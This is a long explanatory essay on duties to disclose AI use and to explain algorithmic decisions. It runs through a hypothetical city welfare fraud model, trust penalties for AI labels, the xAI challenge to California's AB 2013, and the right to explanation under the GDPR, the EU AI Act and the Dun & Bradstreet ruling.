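The better arguments for a duty to disclose AI concern deception and choice. Disclosure does not reliably increase trust, so trust cannot justify the duty. The arguments from deception and choice support a third kind of requirement, distinct from explaining an output and from describing a system. If the city adds a chatbot to its benefits website, it can tell claimants that they are talking to software without explaining the chatbot's answers or giving its error rates. Kim and Routledge call the statement that an algorithm is in use a "minimal explanation". It requires no understanding of the model, so the city cannot use the model's complexity as an excuse for failing to give this notice.

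The argument from deception starts with O'Neill's point that deceivers do not treat others as moral equals, because they exempt themselves from obligations they rely on everyone else to meet. In *Trust and Accountability in a Digital Age* (2019), she describes truth-telling as a perfect duty, one that is not optional and gives way only to a duty of comparable weight. Wanting people to trust you is not such a duty, so it does not justify deceiving them.

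An organisation can sometimes leave out that a machine produced a message without deceiving anyone. A claimant who gets a printed payment slip, for example, is unlikely to imagine that a person typed it. But if a city gives its chatbot a woman's name and photograph, it leads claimants to believe falsely that they are talking to a person. An organisation that foresees such a belief and benefits from it is deceiving people, even if every sentence it writes is true. This argument depends on what people ordinarily assume. If everyone came to expect official letters to be machine-written, leaving out a notice that AI was used would mislead hardly anyone.

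The argument from choice applies even when a person has no false belief about whether AI is involved. A claimant who knows she is talking to software may prefer not to describe her illness to it, or may keep a copy of its answer in case it turns out to be wrong. If she knows that a model flagged her file, she can ask which facts it used. If no one tells her, it may not occur to her that a model was involved, so she would not think to ask.

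Both arguments hold even if disclosure lowers trust. Glessmer (2025) compares this penalty, from a teacher's point of view, with the effect of declaring a conflict of interest. A doctor who owns shares in a drug company should tell patients before prescribing its drug, even though some of them will trust the prescription less. The information is useful partly because it might lower their trust.

The comparison is imperfect, because a financial interest is a reason for caution, while the use of AI may have made the work no worse or even better. Disclosure can then cause misplaced mistrust, as it did for the true claims with labelled images. That is a real harm, but hiding the facts is a poor remedy. Unfounded fears about the MMR vaccine would not justify injecting children without telling their parents what was in the syringe. Health services have to show that the vaccine is safe, and the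 city likewise has to publish evidence of how well its model and caseworkers perform.

### Why voluntary disclosure will be rare

If honesty costs trust, people who disclose will lose out to those who keep quiet. Let *d* be the trust someone loses by disclosing, *e* the larger loss if somebody else exposes them, and *q* the chance of exposure. A person who cares only about trust will do better by staying silent whenever

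$$q\,e < d$$

If being found out reduces trust twice as much as disclosing AI use does, people who stay silent lose less trust on average as long as the chance of being found out is below one half. Schilke and Reimann warn that the penalty for disclosure can encourage people to conceal their use of AI and can fall selectively on those who comply with disclosure policies, even when their work is just as good.

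People have a claim to know that AI is involved, but few of those who use it will volunteer the information while their competitors can hide it. This is an argument for a general rule with sanctions, which would penalise those caught hiding their use of AI and give honest organisations some protection from dishonest rivals. Article 50 of the EU AI Act imposes duties of this kind, and China also has labelling rules.

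A disclosure rule would not remove the trust penalty, which appeared in Schilke and Reimann's experiments whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. The University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI work makes people trust you less* leaves open whether the penalty may shrink as AI becomes more familiar, and the evidence conflicts. Readers who knew more about AI were more tolerant in one study, but Ober quotes Reimann as finding the loss of trust even among people who often used AI.

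Enforcement matters more than the wording of the rule. Höltervennhoff and colleagues report that most social media platforms rely mainly on users to label their own AI-generated content. Some also read information that software attaches to the images it creates, but anyone can remove this by taking a screenshot. If honest users label their images and fraudsters don't, the fraudsters avoid the penalty and may also gain credibility because other people's images are labelled. A weakly enforced rule could therefore leave people more exposed to deception than no rule at all. The danger is greater with anonymous accounts than with a welfare office, which an auditor can inspect.

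### When labels cover too much

A rule requiring the same label for every use of AI would label a fabricated photograph the same way as an honest article translated with the help of AI. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), which reviews research on labels, cites Altay and Gilardi's finding that people distrusted labelled headlines partly because they assumed AI had done all the work. If a label brings the same suspicion on writers who use AI for small corrections as on those who automate everything, it misleads readers and harms the writers who used AI only for small corrections.

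People may also stop noticing labels that appear everywhere, just as many already ignore privacy notices. According to the same review, labels about AI origin had little effect by themselves on people's intentions to engage with posts. Labels warning that a post might mislead, with or without information about its origin, were better suited to discouraging people from sharing misinformation. Legislators should therefore not expect origin labels to stop falsehoods from spreading, though these labels can still prevent readers from mistaking a synthetic image for a photograph.

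More specific labels would answer part of the objection. In a study by Li and Lu, people responded better to an AI-generated news image when the label said the image was used to protect someone's privacy than when it cited lower costs or gave no reason. They still trusted the news organisation less than when it used a photograph. Gentler wording did not preserve trust in Schilke and Reimann's experiments either. The reason to use specific labels is therefore to give people accurate information rather than to protect an organisation's reputation.

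The arguments from deception and choice also suggest where the duty should stop. If software corrects the spelling in a caseworker's letter, the city can leave this out without deceiving the claimant or depriving her of a choice she would care about. But if a computer model chose her file for review, the city should tell her. It could also say that a named caseworker made the decision, provided the caseworker actually made it. A general statement at the foot of every letter that the city "may use AI" would be accurate, but none of the 20,000 claimants could learn from it what happened in their own case.

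### Whether consent entails a right to explanation

Kim and Routledge argue that when people agree to let a company use their data, the agreement already gives them a right to explanations afterwards.

1. When a company will use data in ways nobody can fully predict, informed consent is incomplete unless the company gives people some assurance that they can trust it.
2. A company's readiness to explain itself afterwards is unique in helping to provide that assurance.

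They conclude that a right to later explanation uniquely helps complete informed consent. The first premise draws on O'Neill's work on medical consent. A patient who agrees to an operation cannot know whether researchers will later want to use the tissue a surgeon removes, so she needs a say if they do. Similarly, a company that trains algorithms on its users' data cannot describe every future use in its terms of service. By asking for consent anyway, it invites users to trust that it will follow fair rules and answer for what it does.

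Kim and Routledge derive two rights from this. People whom an algorithm has harmed or wronged have a right to a remedial explanation of what happened and why. Jamie Hansson, for example, received an Apple Card credit limit one-twentieth of her husband's, although they filed joint tax returns and her credit score was higher. People who have suffered no harm have a right to an updating explanation of how the company has used their data, so they can decide whether to keep trusting it.

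To illustrate what companies could explain, they use a model that multiplies each fact about a person, *x*, by a weight, *β*, and adds up the results. A general explanation would list the facts with the largest weights. A specific one would list the facts with the largest products, *βx*, for the person concerned, but this list could leave out a fact that hurt her. Suppose each year of credit history adds 2 points, and an applicant has one year while the average applicant has ten. Credit history leaves her 18 points below average, but it might not make the list because its product is only 2. To correct this, the company has to compare her with someone else, such as the average applicant, as it would with Shapley values.

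The word "unique" in the second premise is the weakest part of the argument. Kim and Routledge themselves describe readiness to explain as a fitting but "perhaps not exhaustive" sign that a company deserves trust. They also suggest that a government body could reassure users by examining algorithms on their behalf, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for drugs. Guaranteed compensation or an easy way to withdraw one's data might help too. If any of these gives enough assurance, consent requires some evidence of trustworthiness but not necessarily an explanation.

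The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on trust notes that people may be unable to trust at will, without any evidence that someone is trustworthy. A company's explanation may not be good evidence, because users who cannot check it have to trust the company in order to believe it. Kizilcec's students felt reassured by a paragraph they could not check. By O'Neill's standard, a promise to explain would be better evidence if an independent auditor could compare the explanations with the company's records.

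This objection is weaker against the right to a remedial explanation, because Kim and Routledge give separate reasons for that right. A company cannot remedy a wrong without finding out what went wrong and who was responsible, and it cannot genuinely apologize without explaining what it is apologizing for. Those reasons would hold even if many other things could create trust. The right to an updating explanation has less support. Someone deciding whether to withdraw her data needs to know who has received it and for what purpose, which a company could often tell her without explaining its algorithm.

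Even in this weaker form, the argument gives a welfare claimant little support. The city does not need her consent to check her claim, and Kim and Routledge accept that a right to explanation loses much of its basis where consent is unnecessary. Her interest in self-advocacy gives her a stronger case because it doesn't depend on her consent.

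## What may be kept secret, and from whom

A claimant who has to defend her benefit has a strong case for knowing how the city's fraud model works. But the welfare office can reply that a fraudster would use the same information to avoid detection. Officials and companies also defend secrecy on grounds of privacy, security, trade secrets and cost. Each of these reasons can justify withholding some facts from some people, but none justifies hiding a whole system from everyone.

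### When people can game a published rule

The US tax authority scores tax returns to decide which ones to audit, and keeps both the formula and the scores secret. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky explains that publishing them could lead more people who did not fit the criteria to cheat, because they would know they were unlikely to be audited.

In *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, Cofone and Strandburg (2019) accept that people can game an algorithm once they know how it works, but argue that this happens only under certain conditions. The algorithm has to rely on a proxy, a fact only loosely connected to what the decision-maker wants to know. People have to be able to change that fact, find the change worthwhile, and understand how the algorithm combines the fact with others. The change also has to lead to a wrong decision. An applicant for a shelf-stacking job who learns that the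 employer's software favours tall people can't make herself taller, but she can point out that short people are better at stocking the lower shelves.

Sometimes the city should want people to adapt. Suppose it announces that it is more likely to review claimants who report a new income late. If more people then report on time, the city makes fewer overpayments.

Publishing the simplified two-fact formula could have the opposite effect. A claimant whose income changed and who also moved house scores 0.85. If the city relies on claimants to report their own moves, a fraudster can leave the move out and score 0.40, which is below the cut-off. Honest claimants would keep reporting their moves, so the model would catch fewer fraudsters and flag as many honest people as before.

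Let *c* be the cost of faking a fact, *v* the value of a favourable decision and *p* the chance that the trick works. Faking pays when

$$p\,v > c$$

Secrecy lowers *p*. The city could instead raise *c* by taking addresses from records that claimants don't control. It could also give less weight to facts that are easy to fake. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) describes a way to train a model to account for how hard each input is to manipulate, so that its decisions stay stable even when everyone knows the rule.

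Complicated models are usually harder to game, because a person would have to change many facts at once. The city therefore faces an awkward choice, because the formula that is easiest to explain is also the easiest to cheat. Better data would not solve Zarsky's problem, because a claimant who has neither moved nor changed jobs would learn that she scores 0.10 and could commit some other kind of fraud with little fear of a review. The best remedy is to review some files at random.

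Openness can even benefit the decision-maker. *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (2020) models a firm that judges people partly by a trait that only correlates with the quality it wants. The firm can do better by publishing its algorithm, even if the trait is very easy to fake. *Causal Strategic Linear Regression* (2020) finds that decision-makers sometimes gain by telling people the rule, when people can respond by improving the outcome itself. But its methods assume new people arrive in every round, whereas many welfare claimants would stay in the system and learn from experience.

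### Transparency as surveillance

Disclosure can also change how the people who make the decisions behave. O'Neill worried that experts who expect publicity will invent reasons for public consumption. Nguyen argues that publicity can also change what they do:

1. Transparency towards the public requires experts to justify their decisions to people without their training.
2. Some of their best reasons make sense only to other experts.
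3. Experts therefore come under pressure to make only those decisions that they can justify to outsiders, and they make less use of their expertise.

One of his examples is Charity Navigator, which for years rated charities mainly by how little they spent on administration. Donors could easily understand the figure, but charities that cut these costs too far had too few staff to work effectively.

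Nguyen calls transparency a form of surveillance because constant scrutiny by a distant outsider is intrusive even when no penalty follows. He makes a similar argument about reasons that only members of a community can understand because they share certain experiences. He doesn't conclude that institutions should work in secret, since secrecy also helps corruption and bias persist. He thinks surveillance is most justified when the people being watched are likely to be corrupt or biased and the people watching them are careful and well-intentioned.

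The argument applies quite well to caseworkers. An experienced one may sense that a muddled file belongs to someone disorganised rather than dishonest, but be unable to prove it. If she can overrule the model only for reasons she could defend in public, she may confirm the flag instead. But the city's caseworkers are much less likely to clear wrongly flagged people in group B than in group A, so their intuitions may include prejudice. Another experienced caseworker could check for this by re-examining a sample of their files. Nguyen regards transparency towards other experts as less intrusive than transparency towards the public, though he thinks it still has drawbacks.

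The argument applies to the people who build and run a model, but not directly to disclosure about the model, because the model gives a file the same score whether or not anyone publishes its weights. Suppose the city promises to keep one group's rate of wrongful accusation within 1.25 times the other's, and publishes only that ratio. Officials could keep the promise by wrongly accusing 4% of honest people in group A instead of 1%. Nobody in group B would be better off, and the number of people wrongly accused would rise from 392 to 833. The city can prevent this by publishing the counts as well as the ratio.

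Developers might also drop a pattern that they cannot defend in public, even though it makes a model more accurate. That would be a real loss in medical screening, but it would be easier to accept in a model that helps a city take away people's income, because those people are owed reasons.

### Privacy and security

The city's training data show which claimants it investigated for fraud. Even with names removed, neighbours might recognise a claimant from when she moved and changed jobs. The records should therefore not be published, and hardly anyone except an auditor needs them. The public can learn what it needs from totals, and a claimant needs her own file. Cofone and Strandburg think showing people the data held about them will seldom help them game a system and may well improve the system's accuracy.

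Police forces give the clearest examples of secrecy for security's sake. Some use devices called StingRays to track mobile phones. An FBI official said in an affidavit that discussing the devices' capabilities in court could help criminals develop countermeasures. That is a fair reason to withhold technical details from the public. But a spokesperson for the Baltimore County Police refused to disclose even the legal requirements for using them, and knowing whether the police need a warrant seems unlikely to help a suspect evade tracking.

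Security claims can also cover the facts that would reveal an abuse. When people suing the New York police asked for data on their practice of stopping and searching pedestrians, the department objected that the data would reveal the location, frequency and patterns of stops. Anyone checking whether the police were discriminating would need that information. A judge or an inspector could examine it in private without alerting criminals.

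### Trade secrets

The case for trade secrecy is especially strong for training data. xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk, argues in *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that a model is only as good as its data. Developers therefore spend heavily to find sources their rivals lack, and would have less reason to do so if they had to reveal those sources. The company that sells the fraud model could make much the same argument about its choice of facts.

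Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, reply that nobody should take such claims at face value. They regard public authorities, and companies in some settings, as agents of the public. Agents may pursue their own interests at the expense of the people they act for, and an agent with a biased or badly made system can claim trade secrecy to hide its flaws. Busuioc, Curtin and Almada also warned that a provider may offer explanations to keep the model itself secret.

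Publishing the fraud model's error rates would not help a rival build a copy. The company's worry is about competitors, so it doesn't affect whether an auditor bound to confidentiality may see the model. The EU's highest court has likewise left a regulator or judge to weigh a trade secret against a person's right to information.

### xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

xAI filed its motion in a lawsuit against a Californian law known as AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The law applies to developers of generative AI, which produces content such as text and images, so it would not cover the fraud model. Developers whose systems are available to Californians must publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary has to address twelve topics:

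- the sources or owners of the datasets, and whether the developer bought or licensed them
- the number and types of data points
- whether the data include copyrighted or similarly protected material, personal information or aggregate consumer information
- how the data serve the system's purpose, and whether and why the developer cleaned or processed them
- when the developer collected the data and first used them, and whether it used synthetic data, meaning data created artificially.

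xAI sued California's attorney general on 29 December 2025 and published a limited summary of its own the next day. Its first claim is about property. Under the US Constitution, the government has to pay compensation when it takes private property. xAI argues that a trade secret consists of the right to keep others out, so compulsory publication destroys it. The law provides no compensation and no way to mark information as confidential.

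xAI's second claim is that the law compels speech. The constitutional right to free speech includes a right not to speak, even about facts. xAI also argues that the law discriminates between viewpoints because it exempts certain security, aviation and defence systems. It says the summaries would mainly help competitors, and that consumers would learn more from tests run by a model's developer or an outside certifier. Its third claim is that the law is too vague, because a developer cannot tell whether a high-level summary means 100 words or 100 pages.

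On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training data law while xAI's case against it continued. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he accepted that datasets could in theory be trade secrets but found xAI's claim too abstract. The company had not alleged that its datasets were unique or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way.

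The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes his reasoning on free speech. He thought the law probably concerned commercial speech, because it informs people about products they might use. The state therefore has to show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary, an easier test than the strict one xAI wanted. He gave the example of a consumer who wants to know whether a model was trained on certain medical data. But he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on this claim, since evidence might show that the summaries are of little use. He was not persuaded by the vagueness claim, partly because the law lists what a summary must include.

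xAI appealed. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports that a federal appeals court heard the case on 18 November 2026 and had not published a decision by 28 November. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The appeal concerns only whether to block the law temporarily. Judge Bernal has paused his own proceedings in the meantime, and developers still have to publish their summaries.

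So far the summaries seem less harmful than xAI fears and less useful than California hopes. Popular AI describes how OpenAI groups its data into broad categories, such as public material, partnership data and user information. A rival would learn little from this, and an illustrator could not find out whether OpenAI had used a particular drawing. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) reports that AI researchers who support the law argue that undisclosed data can conceal personal information, illegal material or benchmark contamination, where a model has already seen the questions used to test it. A broad summary might not reveal these problems, but an inspector with confidential access to the data could look for them. xAI's complaint that it cannot mark anything as confidential is therefore a better argument for adding such an inspector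 than for keeping the data secret from everyone.

Judge Forrest's question matters beyond this case, because a government with an unlimited power to demand information could use it to harass developers whose models it dislikes. But requiring a few facts about a product is a much smaller power. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) summarises the free-speech organisation's own brief supporting the law, in which it argues that courts should apply a relaxed test to such requirements. The problem hardly arises for the welfare office, which is part of the government. The city can also make disclosure a condition of buying the fraud model, so that the company agrees to it in advance.

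### What disclosure costs a small organisation

AB 2013 sets no minimum company size. In AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), a "developer" can be an individual or a local government agency. The duty applies again whenever an update, which can include fine-tuning (further training), materially changes a system's functionality or performance. A hobbyist with no legal department who adapts a free model for public use therefore has the same duty as OpenAI.

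The law makes this easier by accepting general ranges for the size of datasets, and someone who used a single dataset may need to write only a page. A general exemption for small organisations would be a mistake, because an organisation's size is a poor guide to the harm its system can do. A company with ten employees could have built the fraud model, which affects 20,000 people. It makes more sense to base the duty on what the system can do to people.

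Organisations can also share the work. The company can document the model once and give the same file to every city that buys it. Cost is a weaker reason for failing to keep records or answer a claimant who asks than for not preparing a separate explanation for everyone who might want one.

### Different amounts for different recipients

Since each reason for secrecy applies to only some recipients, the city can give different recipients different amounts of information. This is graded disclosure, which Cofone and Strandburg call a differentiated disclosure regime. For the fraud model, it might work like this.

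| Recipient | What the city provides | What it may withhold, and why |
|---|---|---|
| The public | The model's existence, purpose and legal basis, error counts for each large group, and the outcomes of appeals | Exact weights (gaming and trade secrets) and individual records (privacy) |
| A flagged claimant | Her own data, the facts that counted against her, and the rule and evidence behind any decision | Exact weights (gaming and trade secrets) and other people's files (privacy) |
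| An independent auditor | The model, its training data and a sample of files, all in confidence | Names and addresses that the audit does not require (privacy) |
| A regulator | Whatever an investigation requires, including evidence of security weaknesses | Personal data irrelevant to the investigation (privacy) |

The city can't keep these levels completely separate. Claimants, some of whom may be fraudsters, may compare their letters and work out which facts matter most. The city should therefore not depend on a secret that a few hundred people could piece together.

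Information can also be released in stages. Under Cofone and Strandburg's proposal, if published error rates showed large differences between groups or a lopsided pattern of errors, there would be a presumption in favour of further disclosure, which the decision-maker could try to rebut. Honest people in group B are three times as likely to be flagged as those in group A, so the city would have to justify the difference or open the model to closer examination. This puts the burden of proof on the party that has the information. But it works only if the error rates are sound, and a city that counted only successful objections as errors might never have to disclose more.

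### Trusting the inspectors

Under graded disclosure, the public has to rely on people who have seen information that the public cannot. An auditor that the city pays and can replace has a reason to be lenient. SyRI's advisory group had a similar conflict of interest, and external audits of AI developers raise the same worry.

Even if the city published everything, most people would still have to trust experts to interpret it. Nguyen points out that nobody can master more than a small part of human knowledge, so even a society of experts would face this problem. The city can give people better grounds for trusting the auditor by publishing who appointed and pays the auditor, which files the auditor examined, and which requests for information the city refused. The council could also let a claimants' organisation choose a second auditor to repeat part of the work.

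Some secrets also lose their value over time. When the city replaces the fraud model with one that relies on different facts, fraudsters gain little from knowing the old weights. The city could then publish them, if its contract with the company allows it, and outsiders could check some of what the auditor said about the model. But anyone who wrongly lost a benefit before then would have had to rely on the auditor's honesty.

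## Transparency duties in European Union law

If the city is in the European Union, two laws set the minimum it must tell an auditor, a claimant or the public. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, governs the use of personal data. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, governs AI systems and the general-purpose models behind many of them. In July 2026 an amending law known as the AI Omnibus postponed several of the AI Act's duties, so some of those described below do not apply yet.

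| Recipient | Who owes the duty | What they must provide | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployers, such as the city | Providers of high-risk systems (AI Act, Article 13) | Instructions for use | To let deployers interpret the output and use it appropriately |
| Workers | Employers who use a high-risk system at work (Article 26) | Notice before they start using it | To protect fundamental rights |
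| People affected by decisions | Deployers of listed high-risk systems (Articles 26 and 86) | Notice that the system is in use and, on request, an explanation of a decision | To protect fundamental rights and help people exercise them |
| People whose data an organisation uses | That organisation (GDPR, Articles 13 to 15) | Information about the data and, for fully automated decisions, about "the logic involved" | Fair and transparent processing |
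| Anyone exposed to certain AI systems or their output | Providers and deployers (AI Act, Article 50) | Notices, machine-readable marks and labels | To prevent deception and support informed decisions, autonomy and trust |
| Companies that build on a general-purpose model | The model's provider (Article 53) | Documentation of what the model can and cannot do | To help them understand the model and meet their own duties |
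| Authorities | The model's provider (Article 53) | Technical documentation on request | Supervision |
| The public | Model providers (Article 53), and those who must register systems in an EU database (Articles 49 and 71) | A summary of training content, and database entries | To help copyright holders and others enforce their rights, and public accountability |

### Instructions for the deployer

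The AI Act reserves its most demanding duties for high-risk systems. Its Annex III lists uses that make a system high-risk, among them helping public authorities decide whether to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential benefits. The company's fraud model very probably belongs on the list because the city uses the files it selects to decide whose benefit to stop, though the company could argue that the model only selects files for review. Providers can exempt a listed system that does only minor or preparatory work, unless it profiles people, as the fraud model does when it scores each claimant's risk of fraud.

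Under Article 13, the company would have to design the model so that the city can interpret its scores and use them appropriately. It would also have to supply instructions covering the model's purpose and accuracy, the circumstances in which it may create risks, and how staff can oversee it. Where appropriate, the instructions must include the model's performance for particular groups. The city could then learn that the model wrongly flags 2% of honest people in group A and 6% in group B. The company could not tell the city the rates of wrongful accusation, which are 1% and 5%, because those depend on the city's caseworkers.

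Article 13 does not require an explanation of every score. If a system has features that help explain its output, the instructions must describe them. A company could therefore sell an opaque model as long as deployers can tell what its scores mean. It is not yet settled how much a caseworker must understand before she can "interpret" a score, and the technical standards that should help answer this are late.

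### Notice to workers and claimants

Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them. This would apply if the city bought software to rate its caseworkers. Article 26 also requires deployers of Annex III systems that make or help make decisions about people to tell those people that they are subject to the system.

The duty covers even systems that only help make decisions, so the city could not avoid it by having a caseworker sign each one. The city would have to inform claimants without being asked, and arguably all 20,000 of them, since the model scores everyone. A recital adds that the notice should describe the system's purpose and the type of decisions it makes, and mention the right to an explanation.

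### The dispute over the GDPR

The GDPR already gives people the right to ask an organisation for a copy of the data it holds about them and to have mistakes corrected. A claimant could use this right to discover that her file records a move she never made. National law can restrict access, for instance to protect an investigation.

Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows them only under certain conditions and with safeguards, which in many cases include a right to have a person look at the decision, to state one's view and to contest the result. Articles 13 to 15 add a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. Articles 13 and 14 require organisations to provide it without a request, usually when they obtain the data, and Article 15 lets people ask for it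 later.

In 2017 legal scholars disagreed over whether the GDPR gave people a right to an explanation of automated decisions about them. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that it did not, in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*. Such a right appears explicitly only in Recital 71, which is not binding, and legislators considered including it in Article 22 but left it out. Articles 13 and 14 require information to be given before any decision is made, so that information can only describe how the system works in general. Because Article 15 uses the same words, Wachter and her colleagues thought it gave people no more than that.

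Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied the same year in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*. They argued that information is meaningful only if the person receiving it can use it, above all to exercise her rights under the GDPR. They also doubted the distinction between general and individual explanations, because someone who fully understands a system and knows her own data can work out her result. A claimant could do this with the two-fact fraud formula but not with a large neural network, so the dispute mattered in practice.

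### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The Court of Justice of the European Union largely settled the question on 27 February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit agency, rated her as not creditworthy enough. Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency challenged the order in court, arguing that the logic was a trade secret, and lost. But the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had already done enough to comply. The customer challenged this decision before another Austrian court, which referred the case to the Court of Justice.

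The judges held that Article 15 gives people a "genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result. Even if its model is complicated, the organisation has to describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. She needs this to contest the decision, so the explanation has to be concise and easy to understand. Neither the algorithm itself nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because most people could not follow them.

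For a credit profile, the Court suggested it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, which does not justify the rule behind a decision. The right therefore gives people less than Vredenburgh thinks they need for self-advocacy.

The words "actually applied" are also a problem for explanations that approximate a complex model with a simpler one, because such explanations may describe principles that the complex model did not use in the person's case. The judgment does not settle how close the approximation must be.

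The Court did not accept that a trade secret automatically overrides the right, and it ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access in such cases. An organisation that wants to protect a secret must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. This graded disclosure prevents the organisation from being the only judge of its claim to secrecy. The person still has to bring a complaint, and the Austrian customer's case, which concerned a ten-euro contract, had taken years.

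Selbst and Powles came closer to the Court's reading than their opponents. But the right still depends on the decision being fully automated, so the city could argue that its caseworkers are involved in the decision. That defence might fail, because European data protection authorities have advised that a token human check does not count. The Court also ruled in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if someone else "draws strongly" on it. The caseworkers uphold 392 of the model's 588 wrong flags, so a judge might conclude that they draw strongly on the score. The city could reasonably reply that they clear the other third of these people.

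### What Article 86 adds and leaves out

Article 86 of the AI Act, *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, avoids much of this argument because it covers decisions that a person makes "on the basis of" a high-risk system's output. Someone affected by such a decision can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must believe that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

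This covers more than the model's logic. To describe the system's role, the city would have to say that the model flagged her file and what the caseworker did next. To give the main elements of the decision, it would have to mention the evidence against her. If the caseworker had no evidence beyond the score, an honest explanation would reveal that.

The right has several gaps. A recital describes it as covering decisions based "mainly" on the output. The article omits that word, but the city could use the recital to argue that its caseworkers relied mainly on the file. The article excludes systems for critical infrastructure, is subject to exceptions in other EU or national law, and applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. It does not include a right to a new decision. The AI Act's list of provisions whose breach carries a fine of up to €15 million includes Articles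 26 and 50 but not this article, so penalties depend on national law.

*Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, addresses some of these weaknesses. It calls an explanation the minimum people need to detect mistakes, identify unfair practices and seek redress. BEUC wants the EU to issue guidelines on how to interpret the right and how it fits with other laws, to connect it with the right to complain, and to set out a clear two-step route to enforcement. It also wants organisations to give explanations without being asked. Only a quarter of the people the city wrongly accuses object, so including an explanation with each decision would probably reach many people who would never have asked for one.

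### When the high-risk duties begin

The AI Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, days before the high-risk duties would have started. Its final text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postpones Sections 1 to 3 of the AI Act's third chapter, which include Articles 13 and 26. These sections now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), legislators postponed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

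Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the Omnibus does not postpone or mention it. Read literally, it has applied since 2 August 2026, the AI Act's general starting date. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk is in the postponed Section 1. A deployer can therefore argue that no Annex III system legally counts as high-risk before December 2027. The counterargument is that legislators could have postponed Article 86 by name but did not, and that a bank or city can explain its own decisions without a technical standard. Until a court decides, it is not safe to assume that the right is enforceable now.

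The claimant may have to wait even longer. Under Article 111, the high-risk rules do not apply to systems already in use when those rules start, unless someone significantly changes their design. Public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. According to the recitals, the relevant date is when a model is first sold. If the company sells one copy of its fraud model before December 2027, another city could buy the same unchanged model in 2028 and still have until 2030 to comply. This grace period probably covers Article 86 too, since that article concerns only high-risk systems.

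### Telling people that AI is involved

Article 50 has applied to both old and new systems since 2 August 2026, with a short delay for one of its four duties.

| Who must act | What they must do | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Providers of systems that interact directly with people | Design them so that people know they are dealing with AI | The artificial nature is obvious. The law authorises the system for fighting crime, unless the public uses it to report crimes. |
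| Providers of systems that generate or manipulate images, video, audio or text | Put machine-readable marks on the output and make it detectable | The system only helps with standard editing or does not substantially alter the input. The law authorises it for fighting crime. |
| Deployers of systems that infer people's emotions or sort them into categories from biometric data | Tell the people exposed to them | The law permits the system for fighting crime. |
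| Deployers of systems that produce deepfakes, or text informing the public on matters of public interest | Disclose that AI generated or manipulated the content | The law authorises the use for fighting crime. Text needs no label if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Evidently artistic, satirical or fictional deepfakes need a less intrusive disclosure. |

These duties do little for the claimant. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) exclude "backend decision-support systems" from the first duty when the user only sees the output and cannot interact with the system. The fraud model is such a system, and the claimant does not even see its output. An AI-drafted letter telling her that she has lost her benefit needs no visible label either, because private correspondence is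 not published text. Article 50 would require the city to identify its benefits chatbot as AI, but not to tell her about the model that led to the accusation. Only Article 26, which has been postponed, would require the city to do that.

For systems that Article 50 does cover, the guidelines are fairly strict. A notice hidden in the terms and conditions is not enough, and neither is a general statement that services on a website use AI. Calling a chatbot an "assistant" is too ambiguous. A company can rely on the exception for obvious cases only if an average member of the likely audience would have almost no doubt that they are dealing with AI. One prominent notice is usually enough, but systems that give legal or health advice, handle complaints or deal with vulnerable people will probably need to repeat it. An AI agent, meaning a system that carries out tasks such as booking or negotiating,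 also has to disclose on whose behalf it is acting.

The Commission expects the notices to help people "calibrate their trust", which is close to O'Neill's aim and easier to defend than the hope that disclosure will raise trust.

The rules on deepfakes cover content that looks real whether or not its maker wants to deceive anyone. An AI-generated video of a chief executive congratulating staff needs a label, but an image of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower does not. The person or place shown does not have to exist, as long as it plausibly could. The label has to be visible or audible without special tools, so the provider's machine-readable mark cannot replace it.

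People who use AI for purely personal purposes are exempt from labelling, even when they post deepfakes on social media. Platforms that only distribute other people's content do not have to label it under Article 50, although other laws may require them to act. Unlabelled deepfakes will therefore circulate next to labelled ones, and the experiments on labels suggest that some viewers will find the unlabelled ones more credible as a result. The provider must still mark the file, but this helps only if a person or software checks for the mark.

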